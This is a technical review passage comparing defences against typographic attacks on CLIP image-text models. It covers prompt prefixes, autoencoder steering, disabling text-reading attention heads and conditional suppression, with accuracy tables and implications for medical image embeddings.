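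$$L=L_{\text{defence}}+3\,L_{\text{identity}}$$

The defence loss is low when CLIP classifies the altered copy correctly. The identity loss is low when the new word doesn't change CLIP's predictions for the original photograph. Average accuracy on ordinary images was 60.9% with the identity loss and 55.4% without it. Training took ten passes through the data on a single graphics processor.

Azuma and Matsui compared their method with the projection and PAINT on the same CLIP model. The table gives average accuracy on the ten collections without added words, on copies of them with printed words, and on three sets of photographs of objects with real labels or notes.

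| Method | No added words | Printed by software | Real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Projection | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

No method was best on all three. PAINT did best on words printed by software, which resemble its training data, but it helped less with real labels. Even PAINT recovered only 57% of the accuracy lost to the printed words.

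Defense-Prefix is easy to add to other systems that compare images with captions. Azuma and Matsui added it to RegionCLIP, an object detector built on CLIP, without retraining the detector. On pictures with misleading words inside the marked boxes, RegionCLIP's detection score rose from 25.0 to 41.0. But Defense-Prefix can't help a classifier trained on image embeddings, because that classifier doesn't use a text prompt.

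### Switching off autoencoder features

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) removed text from the image encoder's internal signals. To do this, they trained a sparse autoencoder like the one Dreyer and colleagues used for skin photographs. It learned 49,152 directions, or features, from one pass through ImageNet.

Features counted as text-related if their average activation was at least 1 higher on photographs with words printed on them than on the same photographs without words. The photographs came from 100 ImageNet classes. Features that pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity above 0.2) were also included, in case the comparison had missed some. This gave 495 features, about 1% of the total. Setting them to zero in the last layer lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

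| Method | RTA-100 | PAINT photographs | Materzyńska photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Autoencoder steering | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

These are the same three sets of real photographs that Azuma and Matsui used. RTA-100 is their own set of 1,000 photographs, and the other two come from the papers that introduced PAINT and the projection. Joseph and colleagues report beating the previous best method on the PAINT photographs, but that set has only 110 images, so one percentage point is about one photograph. Combining the methods clearly helped on only one of the three sets.

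The accuracies without any defence are much higher than the 47%, 50% and 43% that Azuma and Matsui measured on the same sets. Both groups used CLIP models of the same size, so they may have given the model different classes to choose from. Comparisons within each table are therefore more reliable than comparisons between tables.

The same technique worked less well for a shortcut spread over the whole image. In pictures of water birds and land birds, Joseph and colleagues tried to remove features related to the background. Accuracy on the hardest group, where the background was misleading, rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%. It reached 36.6% when they accepted a loss of up to four points on the other groups. If this holds in medicine, steering might be more useful against a stamp in one corner than against differences in contrast between hospitals.

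### Which repairs could improve image-to-image similarity?

A repair can change the similarity of two images only if it changes at least one of their embeddings. Four of the methods change image embeddings, but Defense-Prefix and naming the written word don't.

| Method | What it changes | What it needs | Loss on ordinary images | New image embeddings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | final embeddings | photographs with added strings | 6 points on ImageNet, 12 on ten collections | yes |
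| Deleting feature maps | an early layer | images that show which maps respond to text | none for trucks with ten maps deleted | yes |
| PAINT | image encoder weights | labelled photographs with wrong names added | under 1 point on ImageNet for a large model | yes |
| Autoencoder steering | features in the last layer | an autoencoder and photographs with and without words | 0.7 points on ImageNet | yes |
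| Defense-Prefix | one word in the prompt | labelled photographs with wrong names added | 0.6 points on ten collections | no |

In these studies, only Materzyńska and colleagues directly measured how a repair affects comparisons between images. After their projection, CLIP was much less likely to match a photograph that had a word printed on it to a picture of that word, and better at finding the same photograph without the word. That is encouraging for image search, but recognising the same photograph is much easier than finding another patient with the same disease.

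Kauffmann and colleagues' test is the closest to medical practice, since their truck classifiers used image embeddings. The other studies mostly measured zero-shot accuracy, which also depends on the captions. A repair might work well by that measure and still leave enough information about a stamp in the embeddings for a linear classifier to use. Researchers could check this by training a linear classifier to detect the stamp from the repaired embeddings.

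None of the methods adds information that the encoder didn't record, except perhaps PAINT, which trains the model further. If contrastive training left PubMedCLIP with only a weak response to signs of COVID-19, removing its response to text would make the classifier less misleading but not necessarily better at finding the disease.

### Repairing the base model or each classifier

Kauffmann and colleagues argue for repairing the base model, which would also protect classifiers built on it in the future. Otherwise, everyone who builds a classifier on it has to find and fix the same problem, and some won't know to check for printed text. A flawed model can also stay in use long after the flaw is discovered because large models are expensive to retrain.

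However, existing classifiers wouldn't benefit automatically. Their weights fit the old embeddings, so they may give wrong scores with the new ones. After a projection from 512 to 256 numbers, an old classifier would have the wrong number of weights. Each hospital would have to recompute its embeddings, then retrain and retest its classifiers, though this is still less work than finding the shortcut independently.

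A more serious objection is that some tasks need the text. A hospital might want to find X-rays with a missing side marker, sort ultrasound scans by the body part printed on them or detect patients' names before sharing images. A base model without text features would be worse at all of these. Some tasks also need other features that act as shortcuts elsewhere. For example, a classifier for implanted devices has to detect pacemakers, even though a pacemaker shouldn't count as evidence of an enlarged heart.

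Repairing each classifier avoids this conflict. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, studied networks trained for single medical tasks rather than CLIP models. They represent an unwanted feature, such as a ruler next to a skin lesion, as a direction h in one of the network's layers. In its simplest form, removing that feature from the layer's activations a looks like this:

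$$a'=a-(h\cdot a)\,h$$

Here h has length 1, so the formula subtracts the part of a that points along h. Like the projection for CLIP, this subtraction can remove useful information that lies in the same direction. Pahde and colleagues call this "collateral damage" and give the example of skin lesions, where a network may not fully separate colours that suggest cancer from natural differences in skin tone. One version of the method limits the damage by applying the subtraction only to images that appear to contain the unwanted feature.

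This version was tested by adding an artificial mark to training images from only one class, so that the mark predicted the class. The repaired ResNet-50 networks were then compared on clean images and on images from every class with the mark added.

| Images | Added mark | Clean images | Mark in every class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | timestamp | 97% | 92% |
| Chest X-rays | higher brightness | 81% | 76% |
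| Skin lesions | black circle, as from a microscope | 87% | 60% |

The repair worked fairly well for the timestamp, the most similar of the three marks to a printed label, though accuracy was still five points short. The gap was much larger for the black circle. A method that works for one mark may therefore not work for another, even with the same type of network.

Repairing a classifier also requires examples of the unwanted feature. Pahde and colleagues reduce the work of finding them by ranking all images by h·a, which is high when the feature is likely to be present. A person then checks the images near the top, corrects the labels and recomputes h. In a collection of chest X-rays, this method found images with pacemakers that the existing labels had missed. But someone first has to suspect the feature or notice it among unusual images, and experts have to decide whether it is medically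 relevant.

Offering both versions of the base model is probably best. Developers of diagnostic classifiers would use the repaired embeddings by default, and those whose tasks involve reading text in images could keep the original ones. A projection makes this easy because a hospital can store the original embeddings and apply W only when needed. Autoencoder steering is also easy to turn on or off, but it requires running part of the encoder again.

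Developers would still have to deal with drains, pacemakers and scanner differences after the base model is repaired. They know which diagnosis their classifier makes and can check which features predict it in their own data. With little extra effort, they can then add a repair like the one Dreyer and colleagues used for redness.

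## Switching off the attention heads that read text

In CLIP models with a Vision Transformer, a small share of the attention heads carries much of the information about printed words into the image embedding. Switching these heads off makes the models much harder to mislead with added text and barely affects how well they recognise ordinary photographs. The method also worked on a medical model for skin lesions, but only in a test that compared images with captions rather than with other images.

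### How printed words reach the embedding

A Vision Transformer keeps one vector for each image patch. CLIP's version adds another vector, the class token. In each layer, the attention heads move information from the patches into the class token. After the last layer, a linear projection turns the class token into the image embedding. A word in the corner of an X-ray can therefore affect the embedding only if some head moves information about it into the class token.

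Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this structure to write the embedding u as a sum:

$$u=\sum_h u_h+r$$

Here u_h is what attention head h adds directly to the embedding, and r is everything else. They found that only the last four attention layers had a large direct effect on the embedding. In a large CLIP model, these layers contain 64 heads.

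A search through a pool of sentences found those that best explained how each head's output varied between images. The top five sentences for one head were "A photo with the letter V" and the same sentence with F, D, T and X. Other heads had lists about colours, shapes or numbers of objects. The lists depend on which sentences are in the pool, and they don't show whether the head with the letter list causes any errors.

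Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*, examined where in the network information about printed words appears. They took photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and printed a randomly chosen class name on each one. After every layer, they trained two linear classifiers on the class token, one to predict the object and one to predict the printed word.

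Accuracy for objects rose gradually from layer to layer. Accuracy for words stayed low through the first half of the network and then rose abruptly, reaching over 99% at the last layer in all five models. These classifiers can only detect information that has reached the class token, so the patches may contain the word much earlier.

In each layer, accuracy usually rose after the attention step and fell after the step that processes each vector separately. Hufe and colleagues therefore searched the attention heads for those that pass information about the words to the class token.

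### Choosing which heads to switch off

Their method is called Dyslexify, after the title of the revised version of the paper, *Dyslexify* (2026). It starts by measuring how much of each head's attention falls on text. For this, Hufe and colleagues used 10,000 photographs that originally had little text and printed words at the bottom centre of each. A head's typographic attention score is

$$T=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}a_t(x)}{\sum_t a_t(x)}$$

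where D is the set of photographs and a_t(x) is the attention that the class token gives to patch t of photograph x. The upper sum covers only the patches with text, and the lower one covers all patches. The 2025 version prints both sums outside the fraction, which would give every head the same score, so that must be a misprint.

A head that spread its attention evenly would score 21.4%. The average in the smallest model was 26.9%, but a few heads scored about 80%. These heads were all in the second half of the network, and the words became easy to predict only after the layers containing these heads.

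The score alone can't show that a head responds to text, because the words were always in the same place. A head that always attended to the bottom of the picture would also score highly. The score therefore only decides the order in which the algorithm tries the heads:

1. Switch off the head with the highest score, so that it adds nothing to the class token.
2. Measure accuracy on a sample of ordinary photographs without added words.
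3. If accuracy is less than one percentage point below that of the original model, leave the head off. Otherwise, switch it back on.
4. Repeat with the next head on the list, keeping the earlier ones off.

The 2025 version stops at the first head that costs too much accuracy, while the revised version can skip up to ten.

The algorithm doesn't check whether switching off a head makes the model read less. It leaves on the heads needed to recognise objects, but it can switch off heads that have nothing to do with text, so the number it switches off is not a count of the heads that read. In the largest model, the 2025 version switched off 59 heads and raised accuracy on photographs with added words by 15.5 points. The revised version switched off only 26 and raised it by 16.7 points, so switching off many of the original 59 was probably unnecessary.

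### Accuracy with the heads off

Hufe and colleagues tested the altered models on photographs with class names printed in random places. The last column shows results for a simpler defence, which uses text-detection software to find and blur the words in each image. The percentages are zero-shot accuracies from the revised version of the paper.

| Model | Heads switched off | No words: before | No words: after | Words added: before | Words added: after | Words blurred instead |
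|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4% | 75.0% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8% | 79.5% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7% | 83.4% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2% | 82.6% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1% | 84.7% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

The algorithm removed at most 10.1% of a model's heads. The largest gain was 22.06 points, for ViT-G, and no model lost as much as one point on photographs without added words. The words were in random places, so the gains can't come from removing heads that simply favour the bottom of the picture.

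Blurring worked better for every model, by almost 11 points for ViT-G. But the software has to process every new image, and blurring protects a model only from text the software detects. The printed words in this test were probably easier to detect than a faint stamp on an X-ray.

The altered models could still read to some extent. Hufe and colleagues showed them pictures of single words, each with a short list of possible answers. Switching off the heads lowered ViT-B's accuracy from 55.5% to 25.0% and ViT-bigG's from 74.8% to 54.5%. Some of the reading must therefore depend on other heads.

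Dyslexify changes only what the selected heads add to the class token, so the patch vectors still contain the text. Hufe and colleagues warn that Dyslexify may give less protection to chat-style models that pass these vectors to a language model.

### The attention-sink test

An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to pass on still has to attend to something. The heads that Dyslexify selects seem to use the class token for this, which makes it an attention sink. When a picture has no text, these heads attend more to the class token and less to the patches.

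Hufe and colleagues examined the highest-scoring head in ViT-B. Its total attention to the image patches distinguished photographs with added words from the originals with an AUC of 0.887. Some originals also drew a lot of attention, and many of these had watermarks or copyright tags. This is better evidence that the head responds to text than its score on words in a fixed place.

To test whether this attention causes the errors, they set it by hand in all the selected heads. They fixed the class token's attention to itself at α and divided the rest among the patches in the original proportions:

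$$a'_{\text{class}}=\alpha,\qquad a'_t=(1-\alpha)\frac{a_t}{\sum_s a_s}$$

Suppose a head gives 0.2 of its attention to the class token, 0.6 to patches with text and 0.2 to the other patches. With α = 0.6, the text patches get 0.3 and the others get 0.1. With α = 0, these shares are 0.75 and 0.25. With α = 1, the class token receives nothing from the patches through this head.

As α rose from 0 to 1, the models became less likely to predict the printed word and more likely to predict the object. One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite relationship, apparently because it uses α for the share of attention that goes to the patches, whereas in the formula a higher α reduces the influence of the printed text.

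Changing the heads' attention changes the model's answers, so the heads do more than attend to text. Muhumuza and Kalenzi found no such effect when they switched off a corner-focused head in a transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Raising α reduces everything the heads take from the patches, so the test doesn't show that they pass on only text.

### Added text on skin photographs

Hufe and colleagues also applied Dyslexify to WhyLesionCLIP, which is based on ViT-L. They printed class names in Times New Roman, Georgia or Arial on photographs of skin lesions from several collections. On ISIC2019, which has 25,331 photographs, the model had to choose between "benign" and "malignant". HAM10k has seven types of lesion and BCN20k has eight.

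They chose the heads using ISIC2019 and the same one-point tolerance. The table shows how much lower accuracy is on photographs with added words than on those without.

| Photographs | No text: before | No text: after | Text added: before | Text added: after | Cost of text: before | Cost of text: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8% | 77.5% | 55.2% | 70.9% | 22.6 points | 6.6 points |
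| Melanoma set | 84.1% | 84.4% | 62.1% | 81.4% | 22.0 points | 2.7–3.0 points |
| BCN20k | 32.0% | 32.5% | 19.7% | 26.5% | 12.3 points | 6.0 points |
| HAM10k | 35.7% | 40.2% | 19.5% | 24.4% | 16.2 points | 15.8 points |

On the melanoma set, the altered model's accuracy with text is still 3.0 points below its own accuracy without text and 2.7 points below the original model's accuracy without text.

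The method clearly reduced the effect of the text on ISIC2019 and the melanoma set, and roughly halved it on BCN20k. On HAM10k, accuracy rose by 4.9 points on images with added text and 4.5 points on images without it, so the text did almost as much harm as before. Switching off the heads must have helped there mainly in some way unrelated to the text.

The collections are also not independent tests, because ISIC2019 includes photographs from HAM10k and BCN20k. Choosing the heads on ISIC2019 may have favoured the method there.

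These results show that misleading text can change a medical CLIP model's zero-shot diagnoses and that switching off a few heads can prevent many of the errors. However, the added words named diagnoses, unlike a hospital stamp or an "R". Naming a diagnosis is the most direct way to mislead a model that compares images with the names of diagnoses. The accuracies also combine missed cancers with false alarms, although a missed cancer is usually more serious.

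Switching off these heads might help a classifier trained on the embeddings less than it helps zero-shot CLIP. Dreyer and colleagues found that text in ordinary photographs misled linear classifiers less than it misled zero-shot CLIP. Their melanoma classifier, built on the same skin model, relied on redness, which may be unrelated to these heads.

### Would similar labels still make images similar?

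Zero-shot accuracy can recover even if two images with the same printed label remain too similar. Suppose the printed word "benign" adds 0.3 to one number in a photograph's embedding and 0.6 to another. The first number separates the captions "benign" and "malignant", while the second affects both captions' scores equally. Removing only the 0.3 would stop the word from affecting the choice of caption, but two photographs with "benign" printed on them would still share the added 0.6.

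If switching off the heads removes only the 0.3, the word no longer affects the diagnosis. But between two photographs with the same word, its contribution to the dot product falls only from 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 to 0.6² = 0.36, which is still 80% of what it was. The heads might instead carry both parts, and switching them off would then fix both problems. The zero-shot test can't distinguish these possibilities.

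Gandelsman and colleagues' sum suggests a direct way to check. Let u_R be the part of an embedding that comes from the text-reading heads and u_O the rest. The dot product of two embeddings then divides into four terms:

$$u\cdot v=u_R\cdot v_R+u_R\cdot v_O+u_O\cdot v_R+u_O\cdot v_O$$

If the text-reading heads make the embeddings of X-rays with the same stamp more similar, the first term should be larger for those pairs than for pairs with different stamps. Researchers would also need to switch off the heads and recompute the similarities, because a head can affect the embedding indirectly through later layers. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads would serve as a control.

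This test would suit the Vision Transformer version of PubMedCLIP. The ResNet version in the COVID-19 experiment has only one attention layer, at the very end, so Dyslexify would need changes to work on it.

### A dictionary for each head

A head can attend to a word without passing on anything specific to text, so *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu et al., November 2026) examines both where each head attends and what it takes from the patches.

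Liu and colleagues trained a sparse dictionary, which works much like a sparse autoencoder, on the heads in the last fifth of each network's layers. A single dictionary for a whole layer can mix information about objects from one head with information about text from another in the same feature. To prevent this, they gave each head its own encoder. A shared decoder used the active features to predict the combined output of all the heads in the layer. They trained on ImageNet photographs without using the class labels.

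They calculated two scores for each feature and averaged them over the features of each head. The Clarity Score is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the images that activate the feature most. A feature for Siamese cats has a high score because its images resemble one another. A text feature may respond to book covers, shop signs and watermarks, which have little in common besides text, so its score is low.

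The second score measures how much of a feature's activation comes from patches with text. To calculate it, Liu and colleagues added a strip of text along one side of each image. For every patch j, they computed

$$r_j=a_j\,(g_j-b),\qquad b=\sum_k a_k g_k$$

where a_j is the attention to patch j, g_j is how well the information from that patch matches the feature, and b is the head's total contribution to the feature. The sum also includes the class token. The result r_j shows how much the feature would strengthen if the head attended slightly more to patch j. The normalised text attribution score is

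$$\text{nTAS}=\frac{m_{\text{text}}}{m_{\text{text}}+m_{\text{other}}}$$

where m_text and m_other are the averages of r_j over the patches with and without text, with negative values counted as zero.

In an invented example, a head gives 0.5 of its attention to a text patch and 0.25 to each of two other patches. The text patch matches the feature at 0.8 and the other two at 0.7 and 0.1, so b is 0.6. r_j is then 0.1 for the text patch, 0.025 for the second patch and negative for the third. The averages are 0.1 for the text patch and 0.0125 for the other two, which gives a score of 0.89. If all three patches matched the feature equally well, every r_j would be zero, however much attention the text received.

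A head counts as text-reading if its Clarity Score is unusually low for its layer or its text attribution is unusually high. Neither score requires class labels. The Clarity Score also doesn't require added text, but the attribution score requires text in known positions and a small test set for choosing the cutoff. Liu and colleagues set α to 1 in the selected heads, so the class token attends only to itself.

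### Comparing the methods

Liu and colleagues tested the same five CLIP model sizes as Hufe and colleagues. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy. For the last column, they used an image-editing model to add misleading words to photographs as neon signs, speech bubbles, watermarks and other realistic text.

| Method | No added words | RTA-100 | Materzyńska photographs | PAINT photographs | Realistic text |
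|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Low clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| High text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

Choosing heads by text attribution raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 55.1% to 70.8% and lowered it by 0.4 points on photographs without added words. Both of Liu and colleagues' methods clearly beat Dyslexify on three of the four sets. On the 110 PAINT photographs, the differences amount to less than one image, and Hufe and colleagues' own figure for Dyslexify was slightly higher, at 72.2%.

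The averages hide one larger loss. In ViT-bigG, switching off the heads with low clarity cost 3.3 points on photographs without added words.

Switching off any heads changes a model, so Liu and colleagues also switched off 20 random sets of late-layer heads in each model, each as large as the set chosen for low clarity. Depending on the model, the random sets changed accuracy on realistic text by an average of −5.1 to +7.9 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 3.9 to 11.6 points. Switching off the low-clarity heads raised accuracy on realistic text by 12.8 to 23.3 points. The choice of heads therefore matters, although the best random set for ViT-bigG raised accuracy by 12.6 points, almost as much as the low-clarity set.

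The dictionary may not be necessary for defending a model. In an earlier paper from July 2026, Liu and colleagues calculated text attribution with random directions instead of learned features. This took less than a minute per model on one graphics processor and averaged 71.7% on RTA-100, slightly more than the dictionary did. The dictionary is more useful for showing what individual heads respond to and for the Clarity Score. That score predicted each head's effect less well when a single dictionary covered the whole layer.

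The July paper's results also show that a few heads do much of the reading, but not all of it. In ViT-H, switching off four heads raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 66.5%. Switching off 15 raised it to 76.3%, and switching off 24 gave no further improvement.

The benefits were much smaller for chat-style models. Liu and colleagues set the output of the selected heads to zero for all patches, since these models often have no class token. Gemma 3, whose image encoder is a SigLIP model, improved from 49.9% to 52.3% on the easiest questions about images with misleading text and from 46.1% to 47.5% on the hardest. Zeroing random heads helped about as much, except on the hardest questions. These results give little reason to expect a large benefit for MedGemma.

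### Suppressing a head only when it is unusually active

Most photographs contain no misleading text, so switching off the same heads for every image can remove useful information without any benefit. Liu and colleagues therefore tested a version that suppresses a selected head only when its output is unusually strong. They measured the length φ of the vector that the head adds to the class token and compared it with the head's mean μ and standard deviation σ on ordinary photographs. The head is suppressed if

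$$\frac{\varphi-\mu}{\sigma}>\theta$$

Suppose a head's output has a mean length of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and θ is 1. An output of length 2.8 is 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the model suppresses the head. The model doesn't suppress it at length 2.3, which is only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean.

With heads chosen by text attribution, this reduced the average loss on ordinary photographs from 0.4 to 0.3 points, but it also lowered accuracy on RTA-100 from 70.8% to 69.4%. With heads chosen by clarity, the average loss fell further, from 1.0 to 0.2 points, and the loss for ViT-bigG fell from 3.3 to 0.4.

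Hospitals should calculate the mean and standard deviation from X-rays without text. If almost every X-ray in the comparison set has a side marker and a stamp, strong output from a text-reading head will count as normal and the rule will rarely suppress it. The rule could also make comparisons between images less consistent, because the head's outputs for two X-rays with the same stamp might fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

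### Letters or the appearance of letters?

The selected heads seem to respond more to the appearance of writing than to readable words. When Liu and colleagues replaced the added words with scrambled characters, the heads' ranking by text attribution hardly changed in ViT-B, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 means identical rankings). In ViT-H the correlation was 0.79.

In ViT-H, rankings of the heads based on a texture or a solid border were much less useful than rankings based on writing in the same place. In the smaller ViT-B, however, rankings based on solid or blank borders predicted the effect of switching off each head about as well as rankings based on real words. Some of ViT-B's "text" heads may therefore respond to the edge of an image in general.

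This could help with X-rays, because switching off such heads might reduce the influence of a stamp too small to read. But the heads, like the feature maps that Kauffmann and colleagues deleted, might also carry detail that matters for a diagnosis. Liu and colleagues warn that their method may miss heavily distorted or very faint text.

### Having some text and having the same text

Liu and colleagues found that images which activate text features tend to lie far apart in CLIP's embedding space, while Kauffmann and colleagues found that shared labels make PubMedCLIP's embeddings more similar. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because images that contain text may not contain the same text.

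Suppose an embedding has three parts at right angles to one another. The object contributes 0.64 to its squared length, the presence of any text contributes 0.04 and the particular word contributes 0.32. These add up to 1, so the cosine similarity of two images is the sum of the parts they share:

| Two images with text | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Different objects and different words | 0.04 |
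| Different objects and the same word | 0.36 |
| The same object and different words | 0.68 |
| The same object and the same word | 1.00 |

A book cover and a street sign would usually belong in the first row, while two chest X-rays with the same hospital stamp would be closer to the last row.

Liu and colleagues' tests support this explanation. They recalculated the Clarity Score after adding different sets of words to 2,500 images and checked how well the score predicted the effect of switching off each head. They also measured the similarity of the same groups of images with DINOv2, which learned without captions. The table gives rank correlations, where higher numbers mean better predictions.

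| Words added to the images | ViT-B, CLIP similarity | ViT-B, DINOv2 similarity | ViT-H, CLIP similarity | ViT-H, DINOv2 similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| One repeated word | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Five different words | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 100 different words | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

With only five words, many of the images that activate a text feature share a word. CLIP represents images that share a word as similar, so the feature gets a high Clarity Score and looks like an object feature. Shared words affect DINOv2's similarities much less, so a score computed from them remains useful. Even with 100 words, 69% of the text features in one late layer of ViT-B had the same word on at least half of their ten most strongly activating images.

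Liu and colleagues explain the Clarity Score by saying that CLIP groups images by visual content rather than text. Their tests show that this holds only when the words differ. X-rays from one hospital often have the same few markers, like the test images with five words, so anyone looking for text-reading heads in a medical model should use text attribution or measure clarity with a model such as DINOv2.

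The distinction also affects which labels can distort an image search. A stamp that appears on every X-ray from one hospital could make those images' embeddings more similar, while a patient number that differs on every X-ray should have much less effect. In Kauffmann and colleagues' data, shared text should increase similarity most among the NIH images, because their labels varied less.
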